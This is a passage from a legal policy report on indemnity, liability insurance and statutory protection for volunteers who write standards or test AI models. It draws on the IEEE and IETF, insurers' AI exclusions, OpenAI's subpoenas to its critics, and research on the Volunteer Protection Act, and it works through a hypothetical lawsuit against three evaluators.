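In January 2006 Nikolich (2006), in *Indemnification*, wrote to all 802 participants about antitrust claims. The board had not yet had to make a final decision on a claim by a standards volunteer. He could not speak for the board, but he found it hard to imagine IEEE refusing someone who had relevant experience, took part thoughtfully, and acted impartially, in good faith and "without a financial interest in the outcome". He then described two kinds of conduct that IEEE would probably refuse to cover:

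- A working group chair sides with one proposed technology and lets only its supporters speak.
- A company hires a consulting firm to place several of its employees in a working group. They disclose the firm but not the company, contribute nothing to the discussion, attend just often enough to keep their votes, and vote as the company tells them.

Both examples are clear abuses that would not worry most volunteers. The reassurance is more troubling. Most of the engineers who read it worked for companies with products to sell, and the letter did not explain what would happen to an honest engineer whose employer stood to gain. B is in that position.

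The next argument was over white papers. In April 2014 the 802 committee asked which activities counted as "duly authorized". The standards association, IEEE-SA (2014), answered that a white paper had to belong to a programme under one of its boards or its managing director. It listed the programmes and added that public statements in any medium had to follow IEEE's policies. This answer is useful because a volunteer can check the list before starting work.

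Paul Nikolich then asked, in *additional question on the indemnification topic*, when the board would decide whether to indemnify a volunteer and what IEEE would pay before that decision. Both questions matter to a defendant who gets a legal bill every month. That November, IEEE's risk staff sent him the text of the bylaw, which does not address timing. He forwarded it in an email headed *Indemnification policy documentation* (Nikolich, 2014).

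IEEE 802's agenda for January 2016 set aside an hour for "final clarification of the indemnification policy" (IEEE 802, 2016). IEEE's lawyers produced an overview, which the committee posted among its procedural documents. Adrian Stephens, who chaired the Wi-Fi working group, sent members a link to the overview and declined to interpret it "in any way" (Stephens, *IEEE Policy on Indemnification*).

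The bylaw itself hardly changed between 2003 and 2022. IEEE added the benefit-plan committees, tidied the description of volunteers and removed a reference to its executive committee, but kept the requirement that Nikolich had called unreasonable. An overview can explain how a board expects to behave, but a later board may disagree, and a volunteer in court would have to rely mainly on the bylaw.

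### The choices a drafter has to make

The policy of the Water Environment Federation (WEF), an American association of water-quality professionals, differs from IEEE's bylaw on several points. *Volunteer Responsibilities and Indemnification* (2012, last reviewed in 2020) explicitly includes committee members, so nobody has to argue about whether they qualify. Other parts of the policy are less generous than the bylaw.

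#### "Shall" or "may"

New York's statute uses "may" because it only permits corporations to indemnify people. A body that copies the word into its own bylaws has not promised to indemnify anyone. Under its bylaws, IEEE "shall" indemnify an authorised volunteer who meets the conditions, but it only "may" support an engineer whose livelihood is at risk for following its code of ethics.

A discretionary clause lets a small charity protect its programmes from one ruinous case and refuse to indemnify a volunteer who behaved badly. A mandatory clause with clear exclusions and a financial limit offers most of the same benefit, and volunteers can read the limits before they join.

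#### Who decides, and when

Both IEEE and WEF leave the decision to the board. The process is cheap and directors know the organisation, but they may be defendants in the same case or want to save money. They may also have been on the losing side of the vote that led to the lawsuit.

*New York Assembly Bill A05795* (2025) lists some ways to decide on indemnity for directors, officers and "key persons". Directors who are not parties to the case could decide, or an independent lawyer could give a reasoned written opinion. The lawyer costs money but is probably the best choice for a small nonprofit whose whole board may face the same claim.

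The body can decide whether a volunteer qualifies for indemnity early in the case or at the end. An early decision is more useful to the defendant, but a late one is better informed, since evidence about good faith may only come out during the case. The promise can treat legal costs and damages differently, with the body paying legal costs at once and deciding on damages at the end.

#### Advancement and repayment

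Under New York law, directors and officers must repay advanced costs if they turn out not to be entitled to indemnity, or if the advance was more than their entitlement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 725*. A similar duty is reasonable for volunteers, but whether the body should ask for security is harder to decide.

If WEF's board agrees to pay before the case ends, the volunteer has to provide a written commitment and "surety of repayment", which normally means a guarantee from someone else or property that WEF could claim. This protects WEF's money, but academics with few savings, who need the advance most, may be unable to provide the surety. A body that accepts an unsecured written promise takes some risk of not being repaid, but the risk is worth taking because the body chose the volunteer and benefits from the work.

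The New York bill would allow an advance only if the person "can be reasonably expected" to meet the standard of conduct. A board could use that wording to refuse an advance based on the claimant's untested allegations.

#### The standard of conduct

WEF indemnifies people who, in its judgment, "acted reasonably", in good faith and not against its interests. The first condition is a serious weakness, because a volunteer who loses a negligence case has, almost by definition, not acted reasonably. One version of the British government's promise to its advisers has the same flaw. WEF may well interpret the phrase more generously, but a volunteer can't count on it.

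A good-faith standard covers honest mistakes, however careless. A drafter who thinks this too generous can exclude recklessness, but claimants often allege it, and the board would then have to judge the allegation. The clearest exclusion follows section 721 and depends on a final judgment of dishonesty or illegal gain, which leaves the board little room to change its mind. But most cases settle, so the body might pay for someone it knows to have been dishonest. It can address this by reserving the right to ask a court for a ruling.

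An exclusion for breaking the body's policies deserves particular suspicion. If the body wants to exclude people who hide a conflict of interest, it should name that conduct instead of referring generally to its rulebook.

#### Notice

WEF requires a volunteer to request indemnity in writing within 15 days after a lawsuit starts, or after learning of any fact that might reasonably be expected to lead to a claim. An angry email from an AI developer could start the 15 days, and the volunteer might not recognise it as a legal event. Prompt notice is valuable, especially if an insurer needs it, but a late request should reduce the indemnity only by the loss the delay caused.

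#### After the volunteer leaves

IEEE's indemnity bylaw names "former" directors and officers but not former volunteers. It covers each person "who serves" in an authorised activity. An ex-member would argue that this means anyone who served when the events happened, which is the sensible reading, but IEEE could have avoided the argument by adding one word. The gap matters because a lawsuit may come years after a standard, and because IEEE's bylaws allow it to remove committee members "with or without cause". WEF, by contrast, covers anyone who "is or has been" a committee member.

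A body may also change its promise after the event. The New York bill would stop a body from reducing a covered person's right arising from earlier conduct, unless the old wording expressly allowed it. An evaluation body can adopt the same rule without a statute. One drawback of the bill is that anyone a court had held liable would need a court's permission to receive the indemnity. New York organisations should check whether the bill has become law.

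#### Ability to pay

A generous indemnity from a poor organisation may be worth less than a limited one from a rich organisation. A volunteer should ask for the body's latest accounts and for details of any insurance behind the promise. If the body becomes insolvent, the volunteer will usually be an unsecured creditor alongside the others it owes, possibly including the company that sued. A body with little money can promise a fixed sum for each person, which looks less generous but is more likely to be paid.

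### A short model clause

This clause is for committee members, test authors and panel judges. Directors and officers usually have a separate clause, because statutes restrict what a corporation can promise them. A lawyer should adapt this clause to the law of the state or country where the body is registered.

1. **People.** The Organisation shall indemnify each person whom it has appointed in writing to a committee, test team or review panel, even if it pays them a stipend or an employer pays their salary.
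2. **Costs.** The indemnity covers judgments, settlements that the Organisation has approved, and reasonable legal costs, in any claim by an outsider that arises from the appointed work. It also covers the reasonable cost of answering a subpoena about that work. The Organisation shall not unreasonably refuse to approve a settlement.
3. **Advancement.** The Organisation shall pay legal costs within 30 days of receiving each bill. The person must first promise in writing to repay them if paragraph 4 applies, but need not provide security.
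4. **Exclusion.** The Organisation may refuse payment, and recover what it has paid, only if a court finally decides that the person acted in bad faith, was deliberately dishonest or made a financial gain to which they had no legal right. The Organisation may ask a court to decide this.
5. **Notice.** The person shall tell the Organisation promptly about any claim. A delay reduces the indemnity only by the loss it causes.
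6. **Duration.** These rights continue after the appointment ends. A later change to this clause does not reduce them for earlier work.
7. **Money.** The Organisation shall tell each person, on appointment and once a year, what reserves and insurance support this promise.

The second paragraph leaves out claims by the organisation, because it would make little sense for the organisation to sue a volunteer and pay both sides' lawyers. A separate waiver of claims for ordinary negligence deals with those claims better. The letter of appointment should repeat the clause or refer to it, because a volunteer can enforce a signed letter more easily than a line in bylaws they never saw.

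### A, B and C under two clauses

Suppose the developer's lawsuit against A, B and C lasts 20 months. Each hires a separate lawyer, partly because B's interests differ from the others', and each lawyer costs $10,000 a month. The bills come to $200,000 each, or $600,000 in total. The developer then drops the case before any court has decided whether anyone behaved badly.

It emerged that the scoring code did count a few refusals as failures. B had told the committee about B's employer but still voted on the pass mark, although the nonprofit's policy required anyone with a conflict to abstain.

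A weak clause might read: "The Organisation may indemnify its volunteers against reasonable legal costs if the board finds, when the case is over, that they acted reasonably and followed its policies." The table compares it with the model clause, assuming for now that the nonprofit can afford to pay.

| Volunteer | Weak clause | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pays $200,000 during the case. The board can refuse a refund because a careful author would have found the error. | Pays nothing. A careless mistake is not bad faith. |
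| B | Pays $200,000 unless the employer helps. The board can refuse a refund because B broke the conflict policy. | Pays nothing during the case. Would owe $200,000 if a court later decided that B had dishonestly fixed the pass mark to help the employer. |
| C | Pays $200,000. The board can refuse a refund by deciding that a person with a stipend is not a volunteer. | Pays nothing, because the clause covers appointed panel judges with or without a stipend. |

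Under the weak clause, even with a sympathetic board, each of them would have to pay $10,000 a month for 20 months and hope to be reimbursed. A might have to accept a bad settlement in the third month to stop the bills.

B's result under the model clause is the hardest to defend. B broke a clear rule, and the nonprofit's donors would be paying for B's lawyer even though B's employer may have benefited. A body that objects could add a narrow exclusion for people who vote despite a conflict of interest, or make the employer's money the first source of payment. A general exclusion for breaking policies would exclude B but leave A and C exposed too.

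Suppose the nonprofit has only $240,000 in reserves. At $30,000 a month for the three lawyers, the money lasts eight months, even if the nonprofit spends nothing on its own defence. The model clause still entitles the volunteers to the rest of their legal fees, but each has to pay $120,000 for the remaining twelve months. If B's employer pays B's lawyer from the start, the reserves last twelve months, and A and C each have to pay $80,000 for the last eight. A nonprofit of this size should not sign the model clause until it has insurance that pays lawyers as the bills arrive, or has capped the promise at what it can afford.

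## Paying for the defence: insurance, employers and defence funds

A nonprofit with $240,000 in reserves cannot pay three lawyers for 20 months, so the value of its indemnity depends largely on its insurer. The policy is usually directors' and officers' insurance, which insurers designed for boards. It covers a test author or panel judge only if its wording includes them.

### How the policy works

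Under a typical policy, the insurer pays people directly if the organisation cannot indemnify them, for instance because it is insolvent, and reimburses the organisation if it has indemnified them. Many nonprofit policies also cover claims against the organisation itself. All these payments normally come out of one annual limit shared by everyone insured. The organisation pays the first part of each claim, called the retention, though this usually doesn't apply when it is insolvent.

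The policy protects the people it defines as "insured persons". Directors and officers always qualify, and nonprofit policies often add employees, committee members and volunteers. The insurer pays nothing to anyone outside the definition. The organisation may still have promised to indemnify that person, but the insurer won't reimburse the cost.

Most of these policies are "claims-made", which means they cover claims made while the policy is running, whenever the work was done. Suppose A writes the scoring code in 2026, the nonprofit publishes the result in 2027 and the developer sues in 2029. The claim falls under the 2029 policy. If the nonprofit closed in 2028, there is no 2029 policy, and A has no cover unless the nonprofit bought an extension for late claims, known as a "tail".

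If a nonprofit reports a threatened lawsuit promptly, the policy in force at the time may cover the suit if it is filed later. For example, if the developer threatens to sue in 2027 and the nonprofit tells its insurer at once, most policies treat a later lawsuit as if it had been filed in 2027. Volunteers who receive an angry letter should therefore pass it on to the nonprofit the same day.

Some insurers hire the defence lawyer themselves, which suits a volunteer with no savings. Others reimburse the organisation for its legal bills, often only at hourly rates they have approved. If the insurer approves $7,000 of C's $10,000 monthly bill, someone else has to pay the remaining $60,000 over 20 months.

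The exclusions vary a good deal, but these are common:

- Dishonesty and illegal personal gain. Good policies apply this exclusion only after a final court decision, and don't hold one person's dishonesty against the others.
- Bodily injury and property damage, which belong under general liability insurance. The worker who mixed the cleaning chemicals would be in this category.
- Professional services. An insurer could argue that testing a model for a developer is a service and needs a separate policy.
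- Antitrust. Some policies exclude it, or cover it only up to a small amount.
- Claims by the organisation against its own people.
- Disputes that the organisation already knew about when it bought the policy.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write many of the internet's technical standards, has been working out whom to insure since the 1990s. In June 1994 the Internet Society, the nonprofit that supported the IETF, obtained $1 million of cover for its officers, trustees and "responsible officials". Postel and Rutkowski told the society's board in *Insurance* (1994) that the cover included standards making.

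The following March, members of the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, began to doubt that the Society's insurance policy covered them, because it promised to pay for "Directors, Officers or Trustees". Coya (1995), in *Re: insurance information*, asked for explicit confirmation that the policy covered decisions about standards, since he expected that "everyone assumes" it did. O'Dell replied that "Directors" surely meant the Society's board and not the IETF's "Area Directors", who sit on the steering group. By the end of the month, Bradner (1995) told them, the Society had obtained an addition to the policy naming the steering group and the Internet Architecture Board, another leadership committee.

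That still left out the working group chairs. One member thought the steering group had agreed that the policy should cover chairs, and perhaps document editors too. Bradner answered that the insurer would soon quote a price. Klensin (1995), in *Re: insurance rider*, pointed out that advisers who make decisions about procedure are just as exposed as chairs. Klensin had recently approached a man to advise on registering media types, whose first reaction was to worry about being liable for an unpopular decision.

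The chairs did not get cover in 1995. Minutes by Mockapetris (1995), *POISED '95 BOF*, record total cover of about $1 million that did not extend to chairs, although people widely saw them as involved in moving standards forward. In July, Cerf (1995) explained in *IETF and the Internet Society* that the insurers' reasoning for covering the two leadership committees "was not considered adequate" for chairs. The insurance covered chairs by November 2004, according to Margaret's (2004) email to the IETF's mailing list.

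The IETF Administration LLC, the company that handles the IETF's business affairs, currently buys directors' and officers' insurance. The IETF lists those covered as the leadership committees, the nominating committee, the company's board, working group chairs, research group chairs, the moderation team, the ombudsteam and the editor of independent submissions. Former holders of these roles remain covered for what they did while in them but, as with any claims-made policy, only if the company is still buying insurance when the claim arrives. The insurer decides whether a claim qualifies.

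The list includes working group chairs, who judge whether a group has reached agreement, but not ordinary participants, document editors or the specialists who review drafts. These volunteers could argue that the policy covers them as members of "duly constituted committees". That argument is weak because an IETF working group has no formal membership, so they probably aren't insured.

That choice makes some sense for the IETF. A company that loses a technical argument is more likely to attack the chair's conduct than what one author wrote, and an insurer could hardly price cover for anyone who joins a mailing list. It makes much less sense for a body that tests AI models, because test authors do the work that a developer is most likely to dispute. An evaluation body that copied the IETF's approach might cover C, whose panel makes decisions, and leave out A.

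The IETF's *Administrative policies and procedures* defines "Covered Individuals" as people who must obey the company's conduct policies. The definition expressly excludes working group chairs, but this does not affect whether the insurance covers them.

### AI exclusions

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an AI exclusion it called "absolute". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full wording and describes it as intended for directors' and officers', professional liability and fiduciary policies. In February 2026 S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG, Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

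Berkley's exclusion removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by "any person or entity". It also removes cover for claims arising from the insured's own "statements, disclosures, or representations concerning or relating to Artificial Intelligence".

For a body that writes AI standards or publishes test results, those two items cover nearly everything it does. The nonprofit's report that a model failed is a statement about AI, so the insurer could refuse to cover the developer's lawsuit under the second item, even though the nonprofit had never built an AI system. If a patient is hurt by a system that met a bad standard, the patient's claim would arise from somebody's use of AI, so the insurer could refuse to cover it under the first item.

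A National Law Review article predicts disputes over Berkley's definition of artificial intelligence, which refers to a machine-based system that "infers" how to generate outputs. That uncertainty could help a shop whose stock software makes predictions, but not an AI evaluation body, which chose the systems it works on because they are AI.

The body might also argue that the exclusion makes the policy worthless. Courts in some American states refuse to enforce an exclusion that removes practically all the cover the customer paid for. But the insurer would have a good reply, because the policy would still cover an employee's discrimination claim or a donor's complaint about misspent money.

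Other exclusions are narrower. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the use of generative AI "by the insured". The words "by the insured" matter to a standards committee, which may write about AI without using it.

| Claim | Berkley's wording | Wording limited to use "by the insured" |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sues over a published test result | Excluded | Probably excluded, because the testers put questions to the model |
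| A rival sues over a packed vote on an AI standard | Probably excluded, because the lost sales arise from AI | Covered, unless members used a chatbot to draft the standard |
| A patient sues over an error in an AI standard | Excluded | Covered by this wording, but the bodily injury exclusion would still apply |
| A former employee alleges discrimination | Covered | Covered |

General liability insurance might not fill the gap for injuries. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard forms, available to insurers since January 2026, that exclude claims involving generative AI. Insurers call these "ISO" forms, after an insurance data organisation unrelated to the standards body. If the nonprofit's general liability policy included the broadest of them, the injured worker's claim could fall outside both policies.

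Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that more insurers were filing AI exclusions with regulators, but that nobody yet knew how widely they would use them. One specialist it interviewed expected "rapid adoption" in most kinds of insurance. Insurers such as Munich Re also sell policies specifically for AI risks. Companies that use AI are the obvious customers, so an evaluation body should ask whether such a policy covers claims over the body's publications about other people's systems.

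Under claims-made cover, a new exclusion can remove protection for past work. If the nonprofit's insurer adds one of these exclusions at the 2028 renewal, it applies to a lawsuit that arrives in 2029 over a result from 2027, before the exclusion existed. The nonprofit should compare the wording every year and ask its broker to negotiate an exception, such as "This exclusion does not apply to claims arising from the Organisation's standards for, tests of, or published findings about Artificial Intelligence." An insurer may refuse or charge more, but the nonprofit will at least know what is covered before it publishes anything.

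### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Insurance is less reliable when a volunteer is subpoenaed but not sued. Many directors' and officers' policies define a "claim" as a demand for money or a lawsuit alleging a wrongful act, and a subpoena to someone who isn't accused of wrongdoing doesn't meet that definition. Some policies cover the cost of responding to a subpoena, but often only for individuals.

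In August 2025 OpenAI began sending subpoenas to people and groups that had criticised it. It was collecting evidence for its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, which sought to stop its conversion to a for-profit business. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas, including The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. These were advocacy groups and funders, not standards bodies, and the dispute was about OpenAI's corporate structure, not a technical test.

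The subpoenas went to individuals as well as their organisations. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, each received one for himself and one for his organisation. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, received his in August, and the institute received its own in October.

OpenAI asked for far more than proof of links to Musk. Field reports that the company asked The Midas Project for the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and for all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law Encode had helped write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin called the subpoenas an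 attempt to intimidate critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief supporting Musk. He said the other groups had also opposed the restructuring and that Musk might have been funding them. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the aim was to find out whether their backers owned stakes in competitors (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). Calvin and Johnston both denied receiving money from Musk.

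OpenAI's explanation could justify a question about Musk's money, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a state law. The judge in the Musk case had also noticed how broad the requests were and was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI pursue some of this evidence. A lawyer told Johnston that he did not have to hand over everything, but volunteers who read a subpoena without a lawyer could easily assume that they do.

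Johnston then tried to buy insurance for legal costs. He told Field that every insurer turned him down, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* also reports that brokers refused to cover the group after the news coverage. Johnston is the only source, and no insurer has publicly confirmed his account, but it is quite plausible because insurers normally avoid customers already in a dispute. A body should buy its policy before it publishes its first critical result.

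Under US federal rules, a person subpoenaed only for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and the party seeking them then needs a court order. If the court orders compliance, it must protect people outside the lawsuit from significant expense. A short letter of objection may cost a few thousand dollars, whereas a full search through ten years of email can cost many times that.

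### The glyphosate panel

Subpoenas to a panel of unpaid scientists offer a closer comparison for C. In March 2015 seventeen experts met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, and classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Thousands of people with cancer later sued Monsanto in the United States, and many relied on the panel's conclusion.

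Monsanto's lawyers subpoenaed some of the panel members for documents and testimony, although nobody had sued them. Aaron Blair, the panel's chair, and Matthew Ross of Mississippi State University both testified under oath in 2017. The lawyers asked Blair about unpublished data, which the panel had not considered, from a large study of farmers that he had helped to run. His answers led to news stories about whether the panel's conclusion was right.

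The agency had told its experts in 2016 that it owned drafts and other working papers, and had asked them not to release any. An American court does not have to accept such a request, so a panel member could face conflicting demands from the agency and a judge. The UN's own experts are better protected because the United States has joined the convention that makes their papers inviolable, but it has not joined the separate convention for bodies such as the World Health Organization. Anyone relying on this episode should check the details in the court records.

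A body can make a subpoena cheaper to answer by giving its volunteers accounts for committee email and shared files, so that a lawyer can search those and leave personal accounts alone. It can also set a rule for deleting drafts after publication, provided that it stops deleting them as soon as it expects a lawsuit. Auditors on California's registry, however, will have to keep their evidence for ten years.

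### Employers, free lawyers and defence funds

For an engineer like B, an employer is often the largest and fastest source of money, and some IEEE 802 members relied on theirs in the disputed vote of 2003. In California, section 2802 of the Labor Code also requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. This duty would apply only if the committee work were part of B's job, which is another reason for B to have the assignment in writing.

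An employer that pays for B's lawyer will want some say in the case, and may prefer to settle by criticising the committee. It may also stop paying if B resigns or loses the job. B should ask the employer to promise in writing to pay until the case ends, and ask for a lawyer who answers to B alone. The employer's directors' and officers' policy may cover staff who sit on a nonprofit's board at the employer's request, but it rarely covers those on technical committees.

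Legal protection for staff varies between universities. A public university may have to defend its staff under state law, but only for work within their employment. A staff member's spare-time coding may not qualify unless the department has approved it as research or public service.

Pro bono lawyers helped Encode, which Calvin told Field saved the three-person group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A subpoena suits pro bono work because it is usually a short job. Finding a firm that will work unpaid for 20 months is much harder, and large firms may decline because they already represent AI companies. Volunteers may also still have to pay court fees and expert witnesses.

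The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund grew out of efforts in 2011 to help the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose emails a campaign group was trying to obtain from his former university. It gives climate scientists free legal advice, and much of its work concerns demands for their emails and data. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund started in 2023 with money from Google. It helps pay for lawyers when people face legal threats over good-faith security research.

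An AI evaluator would have trouble qualifying for either. Someone who discovers that a chatbot leaks other users' data has found a security flaw and could reasonably apply to the security fund, but a recommendation of a dangerous drug dose probably isn't a security flaw. As of October 2026, there appears to be no fund for people who write AI standards or test AI models. Whistleblower support groups can help employees who report wrongdoing at an AI company, but defending an outsider's published test is a different problem.

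| Source of help | Who can use it | How much it might pay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Staff whose committee work is part of the job | Potentially the whole case | Its interests may differ from the employee's, and a promise may end with the job |
| Pro bono lawyer | Anyone a firm agrees to help | Lawyers' time, often for a short task | Conflicts with existing clients, and no money for damages |
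| Climate Science Legal Defense Fund | Scientists working on climate and related subjects | Mostly advice and help with requests for records | AI evaluation is outside its purpose |
| Security Research Legal Defense Fund | People facing legal trouble over good-faith security research | Part of a lawyer's fees, if it selects the case | Many AI safety tests do not look for security flaws |
| Fund for AI evaluators | None appears to exist | Nothing | Evaluation bodies would have to create one |

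Evaluation bodies could start a fund cheaply if it paid only for the first response. If ten bodies each contributed $20,000, the $200,000 would cover forty subpoena responses at $5,000 each, but would defend only one volunteer in a lawsuit like the hypothetical one.

### The $600,000 bill

Suppose the nonprofit in the invented case has signed the model indemnity clause and bought a policy with a $1 million limit and a $50,000 retention. Defence costs reduce the limit. The policy insures the nonprofit, A, B and C, and has no AI exclusion. The three volunteers' lawyers cost $30,000 a month between them, and the total comes to $600,000. The nonprofit pays the first $50,000, which covers the lawyers until partway through the second month, and the insurer pays the other $550,000. The volunteers pay nothing, and $450,000 of the limit remains.

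But the nonprofit also needs a lawyer, at perhaps $20,000 a month, and those fees count against the same limit. The total bill then rises to $50,000 a month, or $1 million over 20 months. The nonprofit pays the first month's $50,000 and the insurer pays the other $950,000, which leaves only $50,000 of the limit.

The table shows who pays under different conditions if the developer drops the case after 20 months. The nonprofit has $240,000 in reserves and pays its volunteers' lawyers before its own.

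| Condition | Insurer | Nonprofit | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy insures everyone | $950,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| B's employer pays B's lawyer | $750,000 | $50,000 | Nothing. The employer pays $200,000. |
| The policy insures committee and panel members but not test authors | $750,000 | $240,000 | A pays $10,000. |
| An AI exclusion applies | Nothing | $240,000, all for the volunteers' lawyers, leaving its own $400,000 legal bill unpaid | A, B and C pay $120,000 each. |

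If the policy doesn't cover test authors, the nonprofit still owes A an indemnity but cannot recover it from the insurer. A's lawyer costs $200,000, and the nonprofit has only $190,000 in reserves after paying the retention. A has to pay only the remaining $10,000, but the nonprofit has no reserves left and may have to close.

Now suppose everyone is insured, but the developer doesn't drop the case and the defendants agree in month 20 to pay $300,000. The insurer has $50,000 left and the nonprofit $190,000, so any volunteers who signed the settlement may have to pay the remaining $60,000. If the same offer had come after six months, the insurer would have spent $250,000 and could have paid the whole settlement.

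This gives the insurer and the nonprofit a strong reason to settle early, and the developer may ask for a retraction in return. A volunteer who believes the test was right might want to refuse. Many policies contain a "hammer clause". If the insured rejects a settlement, this clause limits the insurer's payment to the amount it could have settled for, plus legal costs up to that point. Before signing up, volunteers should ask who can agree to a settlement on their behalf.

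The nonprofit could reduce the risk by buying a separate limit for individuals that its own legal bills cannot use up. If that costs too much, it can ask for a clause that requires the insurer to pay individuals before the organisation. In the invented case, such a clause might have kept part of the limit for A, B and C, but it would not have covered the nonprofit's own legal fees.

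## Whether lawmakers should give these volunteers more protection

Volunteers at a small nonprofit depend on whatever indemnity and insurance it can afford, and lawmakers could give them firmer protection. The usual argument for doing so is that fear of lawsuits keeps capable people from volunteering. Congress accepted that argument on fairly weak evidence when it passed the Volunteer Protection Act in 1997.

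### What Congress relied on

The U.S. Code still includes Congress's findings that the risk of being sued deters volunteers and that, "as a result", organisations have lost board members and other helpers. The House Judiciary Committee supported these findings mainly with surveys. Independent Sector, a coalition of nonprofits, had found that the share of Americans who volunteered fell from 54 per cent in 1989 to 48 per cent in 1993. In a Gallup poll, one in six volunteers said they had withheld their services for fear of liability, and about one in ten nonprofits said a volunteer had resigned over it. Nonprofits' insurance premiums had risen by an average of 155 per cent between 1985 and 1988.

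None of these figures shows that lawsuits caused the fall in volunteering. The committee's dissenting members cited other polls in which volunteering had risen, and research attributing any decline to longer working hours and television. They searched seven years of reported cases and found none whose outcome the bill would have changed. The committee's own report includes a letter in which the Congressional Budget Office described lawsuits against volunteers as "uncommon".

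*Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) notes that Gallup's one-in-six figure covers only nonprofit directors, and that only 2 per cent of them had ever been sued, even counting employment disputes. The Nonprofit Risk Management Center, which advises charities, had taken dozens of calls from worried volunteers but had never heard from one who stopped volunteering because of the worry.

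Horwitz and Mead also searched 40 years of written court decisions and found 60 cases against volunteers who were not directors. Of these, 23 concerned volunteer firefighters, usually over their driving, and only seven were straightforward negligence claims. Another 19 involved antitrust, discrimination, interference with contracts and similar disputes. The search missed cases that settled early, so 60 is an undercount. But the mix of claims matters for AI volunteers, because their most likely opponents are companies and the Volunteer Protection Act is weakest against claims such as antitrust.

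Volunteers who are sued usually win, but the cost of a defence "can be staggering", according to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The statement described the problem better than the Act's findings did, and the Act does not address that cost. Its sponsor, John Porter, was wrong to say that volunteers could now serve "without worry that they have to go to court and hire a lawyer", because someone still has to argue in court that the Act applies.

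### Whether immunity brought in more volunteers

By 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia had given some immunity to volunteers in general. Other states protected only directors or particular groups, such as firefighters. Horwitz and Mead used this variation to test whether immunity increases volunteering. Using seven national surveys from 1988 to 2001, with 19,132 respondents, they compared how many people had volunteered in the previous year under each kind of law. They adjusted for age, income, education, religion and family size, and for each state's wages, unemployment and number of lawsuits.

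In the raw figures, 57 per cent of people in places with some immunity had volunteered, compared with 48 per cent elsewhere. After the adjustments, the gap was 8.36 percentage points where the law excused only ordinary negligence, and 9.18 points where it excused worse conduct too. The study treats the larger gap as a sign that stronger protection attracts more people, but the two gaps differ by less than one point, which is well within the margin of error.

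The main result also weakened under two further checks. The table gives the extra volunteering associated with each type of immunity, in percentage points. Its first row differs slightly from the figures above because every row in the table uses a simpler statistical model.

| Comparison | Law excuses ordinary negligence | Law excuses worse conduct too |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.5 | 8.2 |
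| Also allowing for the year of the survey | 0.0 | 3.0 (not statistically significant) |
| Looking only at changes within each state | 5.2 (not statistically significant) | 0.4 (not statistically significant) |

The first check failed because many states had passed their laws by 1988, when the surveys began, and the federal Act covered almost everyone from 1997. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the laws from other changes across the country over the same years. The second check was limited because few states adopted immunity during the study.

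The federal Act provided a better test because it changed the law in some states and barely changed it in others. Volunteering rose after 1997 in both groups, and Horwitz and Mead found no separate effect in the states where the Act introduced immunity. Publicity might explain the overall rise, but they found little mention of the Act in major newspapers.

The immunity laws seemed to make no difference among people who had been asked to volunteer, which makes the study harder to apply to AI committees. Members of standards committees and test panels mostly join because an employer, a national body or a colleague asks them to. According to the study, people who are asked may differ from others in ways it could not measure, so this result is only a hint.

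The main estimate is that immunity produces volunteer work worth about $4.4 billion a year, but this figure is reliable only if the 7.5-point gap used to calculate it is. The study suggests that telling volunteers how small the risk is, and offering them indemnity and insurance, may work better than immunity and be fairer.

### What is known about AI bodies

No survey appears to have examined whether people turned down AI standards or evaluation work because they feared liability. The evidence from related bodies is anecdotal. In 2003, for example, IEEE 802 members walked out before a vote. They complained that a promise was unclear, which IEEE could have fixed without legislation.

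Lawmakers have heard stronger claims about standards bodies. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a version of the 2004 antitrust act which warned that, without relief, these bodies might have to cut back their work. Testimony at a House hearing on the bill included complaints about how often lawsuits named them. Both claims concerned the organisations, and Congress did not extend the relief to participants.

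AI evaluators may face more legal risk than the average volunteer because they are more likely than a youth sports coach to offend a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Few people know enough to judge a dangerous-chemistry test, so losing two of them could close a panel. These concerns justify collecting evidence, but they don't show that anyone has declined to volunteer.

Lawmakers who want to act anyway have at least five models to copy. The medical, securities and nuclear laws among them have many exceptions, so anyone drafting from them should check the current statutes and court opinions.

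### Extending the Volunteer Protection Act to salaried members

The smallest change would be to add "from the organization or entity" after "compensation" in the Act's definition of a volunteer, to make clear that a salary from someone else does not count. The closest precedent is Victoria's Wrongs Act, which appears to cover people who would have received the same wages anyway. The change would protect B and most of the engineers who write standards.

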